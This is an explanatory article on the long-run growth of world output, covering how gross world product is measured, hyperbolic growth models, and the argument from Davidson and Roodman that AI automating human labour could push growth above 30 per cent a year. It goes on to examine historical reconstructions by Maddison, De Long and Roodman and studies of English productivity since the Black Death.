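# Long-run growth of world output, the case that growth accelerated, and what it implies for AI

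## World output, growth rates and the question of another acceleration

World output is the total value of what people everywhere produce in a year. For most of history it grew too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Growth became far faster after industrialisation, and has been roughly 3 per cent a year since about 1900. Some economists and AI researchers infer from this record that growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, and that AI able to do human work could speed it up again, to 30 per cent a year or more. Others point out that incomes in the richest countries have risen at much the same modest pace for over a century, and see no reason to expect that to change.

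### Measuring the output of the whole world

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of all the final goods and services the world produces in a year, the worldwide equivalent of a country's gross domestic product (GDP). Statisticians include only final goods and services to avoid counting anything twice. For example, they count a loaf of bread but not the flour in it, because the price of the loaf already includes the flour.

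Tom Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, gives another definition of GWP, world population times average income. It comes to roughly the same total because whatever buyers spend becomes somebody's income. This definition is more useful for the distant past, since nobody kept accounts of medieval output but historians can at least estimate how many people there were and how well they lived. It also shows that GWP doubles if either population or average income doubles while the other stays the same.

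Growth rates in this literature are nearly always "real", meaning that the effect of rising prices has been removed. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output at $210 trillion in 2025 and $223 trillion in 2026, a rise of about 6 per cent, but it gives real growth for 2026 as only 3.1 per cent. Most of the difference is higher prices. Historical series remove the effect of rising prices by valuing every year's output at the prices of a single year. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) puts output in 2019 at $74 trillion in 1990 dollars, while the IMF's figure for the same year is $141 trillion, mostly because a dollar bought more in 1990.

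Adding countries' output together raises another problem, because market exchange rates make poor countries look smaller than they are. Services such as haircuts are much cheaper there and do not cross borders. Economists therefore often convert at purchasing power parity (PPP), the exchange rate at which the same goods would cost the same in both countries. In *Purchasing Power Parity*, Callen (2018) gives the example of a hamburger that sells for £2 in London and $4 in New York, which implies a PPP rate of two dollars to the pound, whatever the market rate is. For many developing countries, output at PPP is two to four times its value at market rates.

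The choice between PPP and market exchange rates changes the growth rate of world output as well as its level. For 2026 the IMF projected world output of $223 trillion at PPP and $126 trillion at market rates, with growth of 3.1 per cent on PPP weights and 2.6 per cent on market weights. Both growth rates use the same figures for each country, but the PPP rate is higher because it gives more weight to China and India, which are growing faster than the rich countries.

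PPP figures are also imprecise. Statisticians collect the underlying prices only every few years and estimate them for the years in between. Even for 2021, a survey year, the World Bank's *Global purchasing power parities data released for 2021* (2024) puts the world economy at $152 trillion, while the IMF tables put it at $157 trillion.

It is also unclear what GWP would mean in an economy full of capable machines. The economist Anton Korinek began *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of a draft by Davidson, by asking "growth in what?", because the people who defined GDP took an explicitly human-centred view. National accounts include what households consume and what firms invest, but they have no settled way to count what an AI system might use for its own purposes.

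### Growth rates and doubling times

Small differences in growth rates produce large differences in output if they last. At 0.1 per cent a year, output takes about 700 years to double. At 3 per cent it takes 23 years, and at 30 per cent about 2.6. (Dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives a good estimate when growth is slow, but a slightly low one at 30 per cent.) After ten years, an economy growing at 3 per cent is about a third larger, while one growing at 30 per cent is almost fourteen times as large. At 3 per cent, that increase would take 89 years.

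Davidson illustrates the pace by imagining past changes happening ten times faster. Factories and homes in Britain and the United States switched to electricity between 1880 and 1950, which would have taken seven years at that speed. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000, and by 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones, a change that would have taken four years.

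Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, however high the rate. Growth is superexponential if the percentage rate itself rises over time. Hyperbolic growth is a special case of this, in which the growth rate rises as a positive power of output:

growth rate = a × Y^B

Here Y is output, a is a constant, and B is the scale effect. If B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on the size of the economy, and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. The table shows three imaginary economies whose first doubling takes a century.

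| Years needed for | Exponential (B = 0) | Superexponential but not hyperbolic | Hyperbolic (B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd doubling | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 3rd doubling | 100 | 33 | 25 |
| 4th doubling | 100 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 5th doubling | 100 | 20 | 6.3 |
| First ten doublings together | 1,000 | 293 | 199.8 |
| All doublings from the first onward, without end | no limit | no limit | 200 |

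In the middle economy, the growth rate rises by the same amount at each doubling. Growth speeds up for ever, but output would take unlimited time to become infinite. In the hyperbolic economy, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times of 100, 50, 25 years and so on add up to 200 years, so output in the equation becomes infinite in year 200, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. No real economy can get there, so the date only marks the point by which the equation must have stopped applying. A smaller scale effect only postpones the singularity. With B at 0.5, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the last, and it comes after 341 years. Roodman, like many others, calls growth that is hyperbolic in this sense "superexponential".

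### Why AI forecasters took up a growth threshold

The figure of 30 per cent goes back to an attempt to describe how large AI's effects might be. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, planned to make risks from advanced AI a priority in 2016 and needed a term for the kind of AI it had in mind. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) called it transformative AI, which he defined roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

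A more detailed version of the definition listed three ways AI could qualify. AI might do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that causes such a transition. It might do, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or wages in 2016. Or it might itself be the technology that causes the transition, as with surveillance or autonomous weapons. None of these criteria includes a growth rate, and most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something milder. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, noted that talk of a "4th industrial revolution" typically refers to a much smaller change.

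Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, defining it as AI that drives gross world product to grow by about 20 to 30 per cent a year. Cotra based this range on an analogy with an earlier acceleration, when growth of world output rose tenfold, from roughly 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 to about 1 per cent after 1850. Another tenfold increase, from the recent 2 to 3 per cent, would bring growth to 20 to 30 per cent. Cotra put the probability of such AI arriving at about 50 per cent by 2050 and 80 per cent by 2100.

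Those are high odds for such an extraordinary event, and Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, checked them against economics. If economists had strong grounds to expect growth of about 3 per cent a year until 2100, then AI that multiplied the rate by ten could not arrive this century, whatever computer scientists believed. Davidson defined explosive growth as GWP growth above 30 per cent a year, the top of Cotra's range. This threshold is ten times the present rate and does not come from any theory.

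*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives a stricter version, in which GWP must exceed 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes rebounds from a crash, such as that of the Maldives, whose economy shrank by 32.9 per cent in 2020 and grew by 37.5 per cent in 2021, according to the IMF, but was still smaller than in 2019. Guyana, with its new oil fields, did grow by more than 30 per cent in four of the five years from 2020 to 2024, but it is one small country, and the threshold applies to the whole world. Some economists also use "explosive" more loosely for any growth whose rate keeps rising, though "superexponential" is a clearer word for that.

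### Inputs, ideas and returns to scale

To explain why growth might speed up, economists start from a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. The Cobb-Douglas function is the usual choice:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and L is labour. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the output per unit of combined capital and labour, and is the usual measure of technology. The exponent α is between 0 and 1, commonly one third, and determines how much capital matters relative to labour.

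If α is one third, doubling the number of machines and nothing else raises output by 26 per cent. Doubling them again raises output by another 26 per cent but takes twice as many new machines. Davidson illustrates these diminishing returns with laptops. A billion good laptops would help the people who most need them, and a second billion would help somewhat less. After ten billion, another billion would make little difference, because there are only so many people to use them.

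Doubling both workers and machines exactly doubles output, as if every factory had acquired a twin, so there are constant returns to scale. If A, which represents ideas, doubles as well, output quadruples. This happens because ideas are non-rival, a point that Davidson credits to the economist Paul Romer. Two factories can use the same new solar-panel design at once, but a machine or a worker can only be in one place. The twin factory therefore needs its own machines and workers but can share the design. When ideas are included among the inputs, doubling every input more than doubles output, so there are increasing returns to scale.

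Increasing returns make growth accelerate only if the inputs are accumulable, which means that more output leads to more of the input. Capital is accumulable because people reinvest part of what they produce. So is technology, if a larger economy supports more people who invent things. Labour is accumulable only if extra output leads to extra people. A Cobb-Douglas function has increasing returns to the accumulable inputs when their exponents add up to more than 1. According to Davidson, when labour, capital and technology are all accumulable, growth is superexponential unless the difficulty of finding new ideas rises very steeply. If only capital and technology are accumulable, they do not overcome the rising difficulty of research under realistic assumptions.

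### The argument in four claims

In these terms, the case for another acceleration consists of four claims, and evidence can count for or against each of them separately.

1. The growth rate of world output rose over the course of history.
2. A feedback caused the rise: more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output.
3. Falling fertility broke the feedback.
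4. AI that replaces human labour would restore it.

In the figures Davidson used, the growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent. The early figures are very uncertain, though, and the growth rate may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE.

A rising curve alone cannot establish that feedback between population and ideas caused the rise. Davidson explains this feedback with a simplified example. Suppose that every hundred new ideas, such as a better way to farm or a custom that prevents disease, allow the population to double. A small population might need 3,000 years to come up with the first hundred. A larger one has more people thinking, so the next hundred take 1,000 years, and the hundred after that take 300. Most papers on very long-run growth emphasise a different explanation,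 in which a structural change around the Industrial Revolution, such as a move to production that needs less land, raised growth once and left no continuing tendency for it to rise.

Since about 1880, people in richer countries have had fewer children even as their incomes rose, a shift called the demographic transition. Extra output has since made people richer instead of more numerous. If the feedback between output and population had been driving the acceleration, growth should have stopped accelerating soon afterwards, and Davidson takes the steady growth since 1900 as confirmation that it did. But even if birth rates fell as described, something else may have steadied growth.

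The claim about AI rests on the fact that investors can turn output directly into more computers, but not into more workers. If AI systems did the work of people, including research, extra output would fund more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and raise output again. AI would have to replace people in nearly all the work of finding and applying ideas, from laboratory science to starting companies and running factories, because a few essential tasks that still needed people might hold back everything else.

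This last claim does not depend entirely on the history. Economists designed many of their standard models to explain the steady growth of the past century, and Davidson found that these models, too, typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute well enough for labour. Even a person who trusts none of the models might think it rash to rule out another rise in growth, since growth has risen a great deal before for reasons nobody fully understands.

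The case against another acceleration starts from the technological frontier, the country or countries with the most advanced technology and the highest income per person. Economists typically treat the United States as the frontier. Income per person there has grown by about 2 per cent a year for well over a century, and electricity, cars and computers did not permanently raise that rate. World output grows somewhat faster than frontier incomes because population is still rising and poorer countries are catching up. The IMF's October forecast for 2026 was 3.1 per cent, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). But countries can only catch up until they reach the frontier, and population growth is slowing. Extending these trends to 2100 gives growth of a few per cent a year at most, which Davidson calls the standard story. Growth of 30 per cent would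 be a very large departure from that forecast. Even in 2021, as the world recovered from the pandemic, output grew by only 6.7 per cent by the IMF's count.

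## How world output since antiquity has been reconstructed

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, puts world output in the year 1 at $78 billion in 1990 prices, about a thousandth of its 2019 level. Roodman multiplied an estimated population of 168 million by an estimated average income of $467 a year. All estimates of world output before the nineteenth century are calculated this way, so their accuracy depends on guesses about both population and income.

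Very few researchers have tried to reconstruct output for the whole world over thousands of years. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background report for the book *What We Owe the Future*, found only two attempts that came close to good practice, one by the economist J. Bradford De Long and one by the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose successors still maintain the data. Roodman's series is a revised version of Maddison's that goes back further.

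### Estimating how many people there were

Modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century and only became widespread in the nineteenth. Historians can estimate earlier populations by working back from the first good census if they know how many people were born, died and moved in the years before it. E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield did this for England, working from the 1841 census back to 1541, but most countries don't have the necessary records.

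For earlier dates and other places, most authors use the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who also wrote popular historical atlases. The Yale economist Timothy Guinnane examined their methods in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021) and concluded that for most countries before 1500, the figures are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones were open about this, writing that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." For Burma, the records they cite are a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, but they give population figures back to 400 BCE.

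Guinnane found that McEvedy and Jones often seem to have chosen a round figure for growth and worked out the population from that. In their atlas, Austria gains exactly 250,000 people in every half-century from 1650 to 1800. They also gave the same growth rate to places they thought similar, so 35 per cent of countries grow by an identical percentage between the years 1 and 1000. And they used the kind of economy a place had to estimate how many people it could feed. Population figures made this way are already partly guesses about the economy, which is a problem for anyone using them to measure output.

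McEvedy and Jones also believed that population had grown smoothly. They defended their low world total for the year 1 by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone accepted. Guinnane notes that other demographers have called this reasoning circular. Any smooth curve later found in the data may therefore partly reflect McEvedy and Jones's own assumption.

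For dates before 10,000 BCE, Roodman and others use figures that Edward Deevey published in *Scientific American* in 1960: 125,000 people a million years ago, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.3 million in 25,000 BCE. Deevey multiplied the area people lived in by a guess at population density. For 300,000 BCE, he assumed about one person per 80 square kilometres across 85 million square kilometres. The economist Robin Hanson dismissed these numbers as "forty year old speculations" and preferred a newer estimate by Kenneth Weiss, of half a million people at some time between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. But Roodman redid Weiss's multiplication and got 9.65 million, and Weiss agreed that the paper probably contained a mistake. Roodman kept Deevey's figures because nobody had clearly improved on them.

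Published totals for world population rarely differ by more than 30 per cent where they overlap, but they are not independent, because the researchers who compiled them copied and adjusted one another's figures. De Long (1998) also notes, in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, that agreement among the estimates does not show that they are right. Maddison took most pre-1500 figures from McEvedy and Jones, changing 23 per cent of their country estimates for the year 1000 and 40 per cent of those for 1500. HYDE, a database of past population and land use that climate modellers rely on, combines McEvedy and Jones, Maddison, and a third source that appears to copy a fourth. Roodman found no sign that HYDE added new information, so he did not use its population figures.

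### Maddison's estimates of income

Maddison put average world income at $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500, all in 1990 dollars at purchasing power parity. For most places, he started from the earliest year with real data on output and made rough estimates for earlier years, working backwards towards $400 a year, a figure meant to represent bare subsistence. He used the share of people living in towns or working on farms as a guide where he had that data.

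Where Maddison had no evidence to guide him, he made assumptions. For example, according to an EH.net review of his 2001 book *The World Economy*, he assumed that income per person in Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden grew by 0.17 per cent a year from 1500 to 1820, and that income per person in Canada, Australia and New Zealand was $400 in 1500, 1600 and 1700.

The harshest critic of this method is the economic historian Gregory Clark, who reviewed *Contours of the World Economy 1-2030 AD*, a later book in which Maddison extended the estimates back to the year 1. Clark called all the numbers for years before 1820 "fictions". For the year 1000, 26 of Maddison's 27 figures for countries and regions lie between $400 and $450, so they depend almost entirely on the $400 floor, which Maddison never justified. Clark calculated that $400 a year would buy about three-quarters of a kilogram of bread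 a day, or 1,500 kilocalories, with nothing left for clothes, fuel or shelter. Anthropologists who recorded what surviving hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators ate found a median of 2,340 kilocalories a day, much of it from meat, which costs more than bread. Clark therefore put the income of even the simplest societies at twice Maddison's floor or more. Skeletons are consistent with this, since they show that Stone Age Europeans stood about 169 centimetres tall, slightly taller than Englishmen in 1820.

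The growth before 1820 comes from the choice of floor. Most societies had incomes well above $400 by 1820, when the data improve, so a series that starts near $400 has to rise. Clark points out that if Maddison had chosen $700, the series would show no growth between the year 1 and 1820. Newer research also suggests that some ancient people were better off than Maddison's floor implies. Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy* quotes the economic historian Emanuele Felice, who mentions estimates of about $700 a year for the Roman world and $600 for ancient Mesopotamia. Both were probably rich places for their time, so a world average of $467 could still be right.

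The Maddison Project, a group of researchers, has continued Maddison's work since his death in 2010. Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) announced the newest release, the 2023 version, which includes incomes for 13 countries from centuries before the Industrial Revolution. That version covers 169 countries and runs to 2022, according to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*. The project's work has greatly improved the histories of particular countries, but nobody has replaced Maddison's world totals for antiquity. The world series in Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, which runs from the year 1 to 2025 and was last updated in July 2026, still draws on his 2010 database.

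### De Long's method

De Long wanted a series going back a million years, when there were no towns or wages from which to estimate income, so he inferred income from population growth. He reasoned that in a Malthusian economy, extra output allows more children to survive, and population grows until income per person falls back towards subsistence. Fast population growth should therefore mean that people have more than they need to survive.

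De Long compared population growth with income per person in Maddison's data from 1820 to about the Second World War. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth was associated with an extra $1,165 of income per person, and the fit was close. De Long then applied the same relationship to earlier dates. It gives an income of about $340 per person when population hardly grew, as in the Stone Age. Around the year 1, De Long's smoothed rate of population growth was 0.055 per cent a year, which adds $64 and brings income per person to $404. Multiplying that by a population of 170 million gives a world output of $69 billion.

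De Long then made a second adjustment, for new goods. Maddison's method values past output at recent prices, and does not account for the goods that people at the time could not buy at any price. The economist William Nordhaus had argued that such methods badly understate growth since 1800. De Long guessed that three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, which suggests that the range of goods had quadrupled. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of different goods, so De Long added a fourfold increase in output per person between 1800 and 2000, a size he called "somewhat arbitrary". This cuts income per person in the year 1 from $404 to $109, and world output from $69 billion to $18.5 billion.

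De Long also published the series without this adjustment, and some later users have preferred the unadjusted version. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used that version in *Historical economic growth trends*.

Roodman dropped both steps. The link between income and population growth comes from a century when the world was escaping from Malthusian conditions, and there is little reason to expect it in the thousands of years when those conditions held. It also fits poorly with figures Maddison later published, in which average income fell slightly between the years 1 and 1000 and then rose by a quarter by 1500. De Long's method had produced a large rise in the first period and very little in the second. Roodman accepted the argument about new goods but thought it must apply to earlier centuries too, since people in many places had better and more varied goods in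 1800 than in 800. With no way to measure those gains, Roodman made no adjustment for any period.

### Roodman's series

Roodman assumed an income of $400 in 10,000 BCE and before, and took Maddison's world averages for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 onwards. The figure for 1500 is $625 instead of $566 because Roodman included the Maddison Project's revisions for Western Europe. For the dates in between, which had population estimates but no incomes, Roodman assumed that income moved in step with population, in proportional terms, between known incomes.

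The table shows some of the results. Population is in millions, income in 1990 dollars and output in billions of 1990 dollars. The last column is the average growth of output since the date in the row above, calculated from Roodman's figures.

| Year | Population | Income per person | World output | Growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 | |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 404 | 2.0 | 0.005 |
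| 1000 BCE | 50 | 444 | 22 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 168 | 467 | 78 | 0.13 |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 | 0.04 |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 | 0.17 |
| 1700 | 603 | 658 | 397 | 0.19 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | 0.52 |
| 1870 | 1,276 | 884 | 1,128 | 0.84 |
| 1913 | 1,793 | 1,543 | 2,767 | 2.1 |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 | 1.8 |
| 1973 | 3,923 | 4,081 | 16,009 | 4.9 |
| 2000 | 6,077 | 6,057 | 36,806 | 3.1 |
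| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 | 3.7 |

The row for 1000 BCE shows how the method works. McEvedy and Jones give a population of 50 million. Population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 168 million in the year 1, doubling about 5.4 times. By 1000 BCE it had doubled 3.6 times, or 68 per cent of that total. Roodman therefore assumed that income per person had made 68 per cent of its rise from $400 to $467, in proportional terms, which gives $444. Multiplying by 50 million people gives output of $22.2 billion. This is 11 times the figure for 5000 BCE, which implies average growth of 0.06 per cent a year over the 4,000 years.

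Roodman had to fill in income this way for 18 of the 22 dates between 10,000 BCE and 1500. At those dates, the output figure contains no information about income beyond what is in the population figure. The rule can also get the direction of income changes wrong. World population fell between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death, so Roodman's series has average income falling from $551 to $541. Historians think incomes in Europe rose after the plague, and Roodman acknowledges the problem.

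The income figures have little effect on estimates of early output because, as Roodman points out, nearly all the growth was in population. From 10,000 BCE to 1820, population rose 260-fold while income per person less than doubled. Between 1820 and 2019, population rose about sevenfold and income per person almost fourteenfold, so output grew to 99 times its 1820 level.

### What the errors do to the growth rates

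HYDE gives rough margins of error for its population estimates of plus or minus 1 per cent in 2000, 5 per cent in 1900, 25 per cent in 1700, 75 per cent in the year 1 and 100 per cent in 10,000 BCE. It does not say how likely the true figures are to fall within these margins. An error of 100 per cent could mean that nobody was alive, so the margins are better read as grades of reliability than as exact limits. Errors in the income estimates add to the uncertainty about output.

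For the year 1, a 75 per cent margin of error puts world population anywhere from 42 million to 294 million. With an income of $467 per person, world output would have been between $20 billion and $137 billion. This wide range has only a small effect on growth over many centuries. In Roodman's series, output grew by 0.12 per cent a year between the year 1 and 1820. Starting from 42 million people raises that rate to 0.20 per cent, and starting from 294 million lowers it to 0.09 per cent. Changing only the income, from $467 to the $700 in Clark's example, lowers the rate from 0.12 to 0.10 per cent. Clark's objection is therefore much more damaging to Maddison's history of living standards than to the history of total output.

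Growth from 1820 to 2019 averaged 2.3 per cent a year, too far above earlier growth for any plausible error in the early data to explain the difference. If output had grown at 2.3 per cent a year since the year 1, world output in that year would have been worth less than a thousandth of a cent. An error in the starting figure affects the growth rate more over a shorter period, but even with HYDE's 25 per cent margin for 1700, growth over the next 120 years was only between 0.3 and 0.8 per cent a year. Allowing for new goods would probably widen the gap between modern and earlier growth. In De Long's series, output grows by 2.1 per cent a year from 1800 to 2000 without this adjustment and by 2.8 per cent with it.

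It is much harder to compare one early period with another. HYDE's margins shrink steadily over time, to about 46 per cent in 1000 and 31 per cent in 1500. Within those margins, population growth between the years 1 and 1000 could have been anything from −0.07 to 0.22 per cent a year. The range for 1000 to 1500 is nearly the same, at −0.05 to 0.28 per cent. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because these extremes require large errors in opposite directions at the two dates, and estimates made with the same methods are more likely to err in the same direction. But the figures are too rough to establish that growth was faster after 1000 than before.

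Assumptions about income also change the shape of the curve. De Long published another version of his series, closer to Maddison's approach, in which income stays constant until 1500. The population figures in both this version and his main series are almost the same as Roodman's, so nearly all of the differences below come from income.

| Method | Output growth, 1 to 1000 (% a year) | Output growth, 1000 to 1500 (% a year) |
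|---|---|---|
| Roodman: Maddison's incomes with revisions | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| De Long: income inferred from population growth | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| De Long: constant income before 1500 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Growth roughly quadruples after the year 1000 in Roodman's series, but rises by little more than half in De Long's main series. Roodman's series therefore shows a strong early sign of acceleration and De Long's a weak one, although hardly any of the difference comes from new evidence about population size.

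For the period before the year 1, changing a single population estimate can reverse the order of the growth rates. Most authors put world population at about 5 million in 5000 BCE, which implies very slow growth over the previous 5,000 years and growth more than ten times as fast over the next 4,000. De Long mentions one exception, the agricultural scientist Kenneth Blaxter, whose estimate for 5000 BCE is about 40 million. Combined with the usual figures for 10,000 and 1000 BCE, his estimate makes growth faster before 5000 BCE than after it. Blaxter may well be wrong, but the other authors agree largely because they used one another's work.

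The margins of error are narrower for 1500 to 1820, but Maddison also assumed growth rates for whole countries in this period. Only a few countries kept good enough records of wages, prices and output to show whether incomes were already rising before the Industrial Revolution.

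## Studies of single countries and when sustained growth began

England has the longest good records of this kind. Economists have wages and prices for nearly every decade since the early thirteenth century, along with population estimates from manor records and, after 1540, parish registers. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used these records to estimate that English productivity started to grow around 1600.

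### Why wages rose after the Black Death

Wages can rise without better technology. The Black Death reached England in 1348 and killed about a third of the population within three years. Later outbreaks brought the loss to more than half within a century. Real wages rose steeply over the same period.

Wages rose because far fewer people were left to work the same amount of land. The survivors could give up the poorest fields or turn them over to sheep, so each worker produced more, and landlords short of labour had to pay more. When the population recovered after 1450, people went back to farming the poorer land and wages fell again.

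Bouscasse and colleagues describe this with a simple formula:

wage = c × A × (Z / L)^s

A is productivity, Z is the amount of land, L is the number of workers and c is a constant. The exponent s determines how much wages fall as the land gets more crowded. It was estimated by comparing wages and population in the 1340s and the 1360s, on the assumption that the plague caused nearly all the change between them. The 1350s were left out because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their old level. The estimate is 0.70, so halving the population raises wages by 62 per cent if productivity stays the same.

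With s known, any lasting change in wages that population cannot explain counts as a change in productivity. By 1630, English wages and population were both back almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in between, the same number of people would have earned more. In the following decades, wages began to rise above the level that the old relationship between population and wages predicts.

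The method assumes that employers paid workers roughly what they added to output, which is doubtful in a country where serfdom had only recently ended. But if employers always underpaid by the same proportion, this would not affect the growth rates, and a slow change in that proportion would distort them only a little.

### How fast English productivity grew

The estimates after 1600 depend heavily on what the model includes. The table gives growth in per cent per decade, with 95 per cent ranges in brackets.

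| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 (−1 to 2) | 4 (2 to 9) | 19 (17 to 22) |
| Adding capital | 0 (−1 to 1) | 3 (1 to 5) | 16 (11 to 20) |
| Also letting land matter less after 1760 | 0 (−1 to 1) | 2 (1 to 4) | 5 (3 to 8) |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version, because coal was making land less important. Before steam engines, most energy came from animals, people and firewood, which all needed land for fodder, food or trees. Between 1700 and 1850, the energy that England and Wales got from coal rose twentyfold, while energy from all other sources together rose by about 70 per cent. As land mattered less, population growth pushed wages down less than before, so the model can explain the rise in wages with less productivity growth. Whether the switch to coal counts as a gain in productivity is partly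 a matter of definition, but output grew faster either way.

In every version productivity growth is zero before 1600 and positive afterwards, but the date when growth began is less certain. The simplest version gives a 60 per cent chance that it began before 1640 and a 73 per cent chance before 1680. Growth probably started before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which some economists credit with making property secure enough for growth. Bouscasse and colleagues mention printing, overseas trade and the sale of monastery lands as possible causes, though the timing alone is not enough to choose between them.

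### The growth of total output

The argument about acceleration concerns total output, which wages and productivity do not directly measure. The main source for total output is *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2015), which reconstructs national accounts by estimating what farms, industries and services produced each year. It calculates farm output by multiplying acres by yields and animals by output per animal, using manorial accounts up to 1492, inventories of dead farmers' property from 1553 and farm accounts from 1720. Its industrial sources include records of wool exports, taxes on tin and lists of working blast furnaces. The service estimates are weaker because they rest on the assumption that housing and domestic service grew in line with population.

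The table shows growth in per cent a year, from Broadberry (2022), *British Economic Growth and Development*. The second row is an average of the figures for five half-centuries. The table covers England up to 1700, Great Britain up to the 1850s and the United Kingdom after 1870.

| Period | Population | Output per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1350s–1400s | −1.06 | 0.76 | −0.30 |
| 1400s–1650s | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
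| 1650s–1700 | −0.04 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 1700–1750s | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 1750s–1800s | 0.77 | 0.44 | 1.21 |
| 1800s–1850s | 1.34 | 0.74 | 2.08 |
| 1870–1913 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

Output per person grew as fast after the Black Death as it did in the early nineteenth century. After the plague, however, it grew only because population fell faster than total output. In the nineteenth century, total output, population and output per person all rose.

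Total output grew about five times as fast in the early nineteenth century as between the 1400s and the 1650s. No plausible error in the accounts could explain a difference that large. The change took about two centuries, and growth slowed temporarily in the early 1700s. Faster population growth accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in the growth rate of output between the early eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries.

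Broadberry also divides growth into the contributions of labour, schooling, capital, land and total factor productivity (TFP). In this breakdown, TFP falls slightly between the 1450s and the 1640s, then rises by 3 to 5 per cent a decade. Bouscasse and colleagues found something close to this by a very different method, though the rise starts somewhat later in Broadberry's estimates.

### The dispute over medieval incomes

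According to Broadberry's team, output per person in England doubled between 1270 and 1700. Gregory Clark, the critic of Maddison's early figures, thinks it hardly rose before 1800. In *The macroeconomic aggregates for England, 1209–2008*, Clark (2010) estimated national income by adding up wages, rents and returns on property. Daily wages show no lasting rise between 1200 and 1800, and neither do the income figures based on them.

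Most of the disagreement is about how many days people worked. Clark assumes 300 days a year throughout. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues think the working year may have grown from as few as 165 days after the Black Death to more than 300 during the Industrial Revolution (*Clark's Malthus delusion*, 2018). If so, yearly earnings could have nearly doubled while the daily wage stayed the same.

In *Before the Dawn*, Clark and McComb (2021) tested this with the pay of workers whose employers fed them. In 1834, when labourers worked at least 300 days a year, a day's food cost 40 per cent of a day's wage. If medieval labourers had worked only 100 to 150 days, as another recent estimate suggests, each day's wage would have had to feed them for two or three days, so a day's food should have cost 15 to 20 per cent of the wage. Even a working year of 165 days would imply only about 22 per cent.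 In the records from 1350 to 1602, the average is 41 per cent. Clark and McComb also found that Exeter in 1377 had 28 sellers of meat and fish and only 13 bakers, which suggests that people ate well.

This is good evidence against very short working years, but it assumes that labourers lived mainly on their wages, which may not be true of those who had their own land. Clark's figures also have a problem, because according to Broadberry and colleagues they require at least 18 million acres of English ploughland in 1290, more than the 13.8 million that farmers ploughed in 1871.

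The dispute affects estimates of living standards more than the date when productivity began to grow. Bouscasse and colleagues used Clark's wage series. When they allowed for large changes in days worked, productivity growth still began around 1600, but at 3 per cent a decade instead of 2. Clark's earlier study of farm wages, *The long march of history*, also concluded that technology did not advance from 1250 to 1600. In Clark's later series, the economy was no more efficient in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, but part of the gap between that series and the other estimates came from a calculation error for the 1540s, which Clark has since corrected.

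### Earlier spells of growth

Other places grew for a century or more before England did. The historian Jack Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, argues that many premodern economies had such periods, which he calls efflorescences, when population and living standards rose and technology improved. Commonly cited examples include ancient Greece and Rome, Song China and the Dutch Republic.

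The Dutch case is the best documented. Clark and McComb cite a reconstruction by Jan Luiten van Zanden and Bas van Leeuwen in which Dutch output per person in the 1790s was 2.75 times its level in 1347, but they doubt this reconstruction for the same reasons they doubt the English accounts. Dutch daily wages, like English ones, show no clear upward trend. In Broadberry's comparison, the Netherlands overtook Italy during the Dutch Golden Age and largely kept its gains when growth slowed. In Italy and Spain, periods of growth tended to give way to periods of decline.

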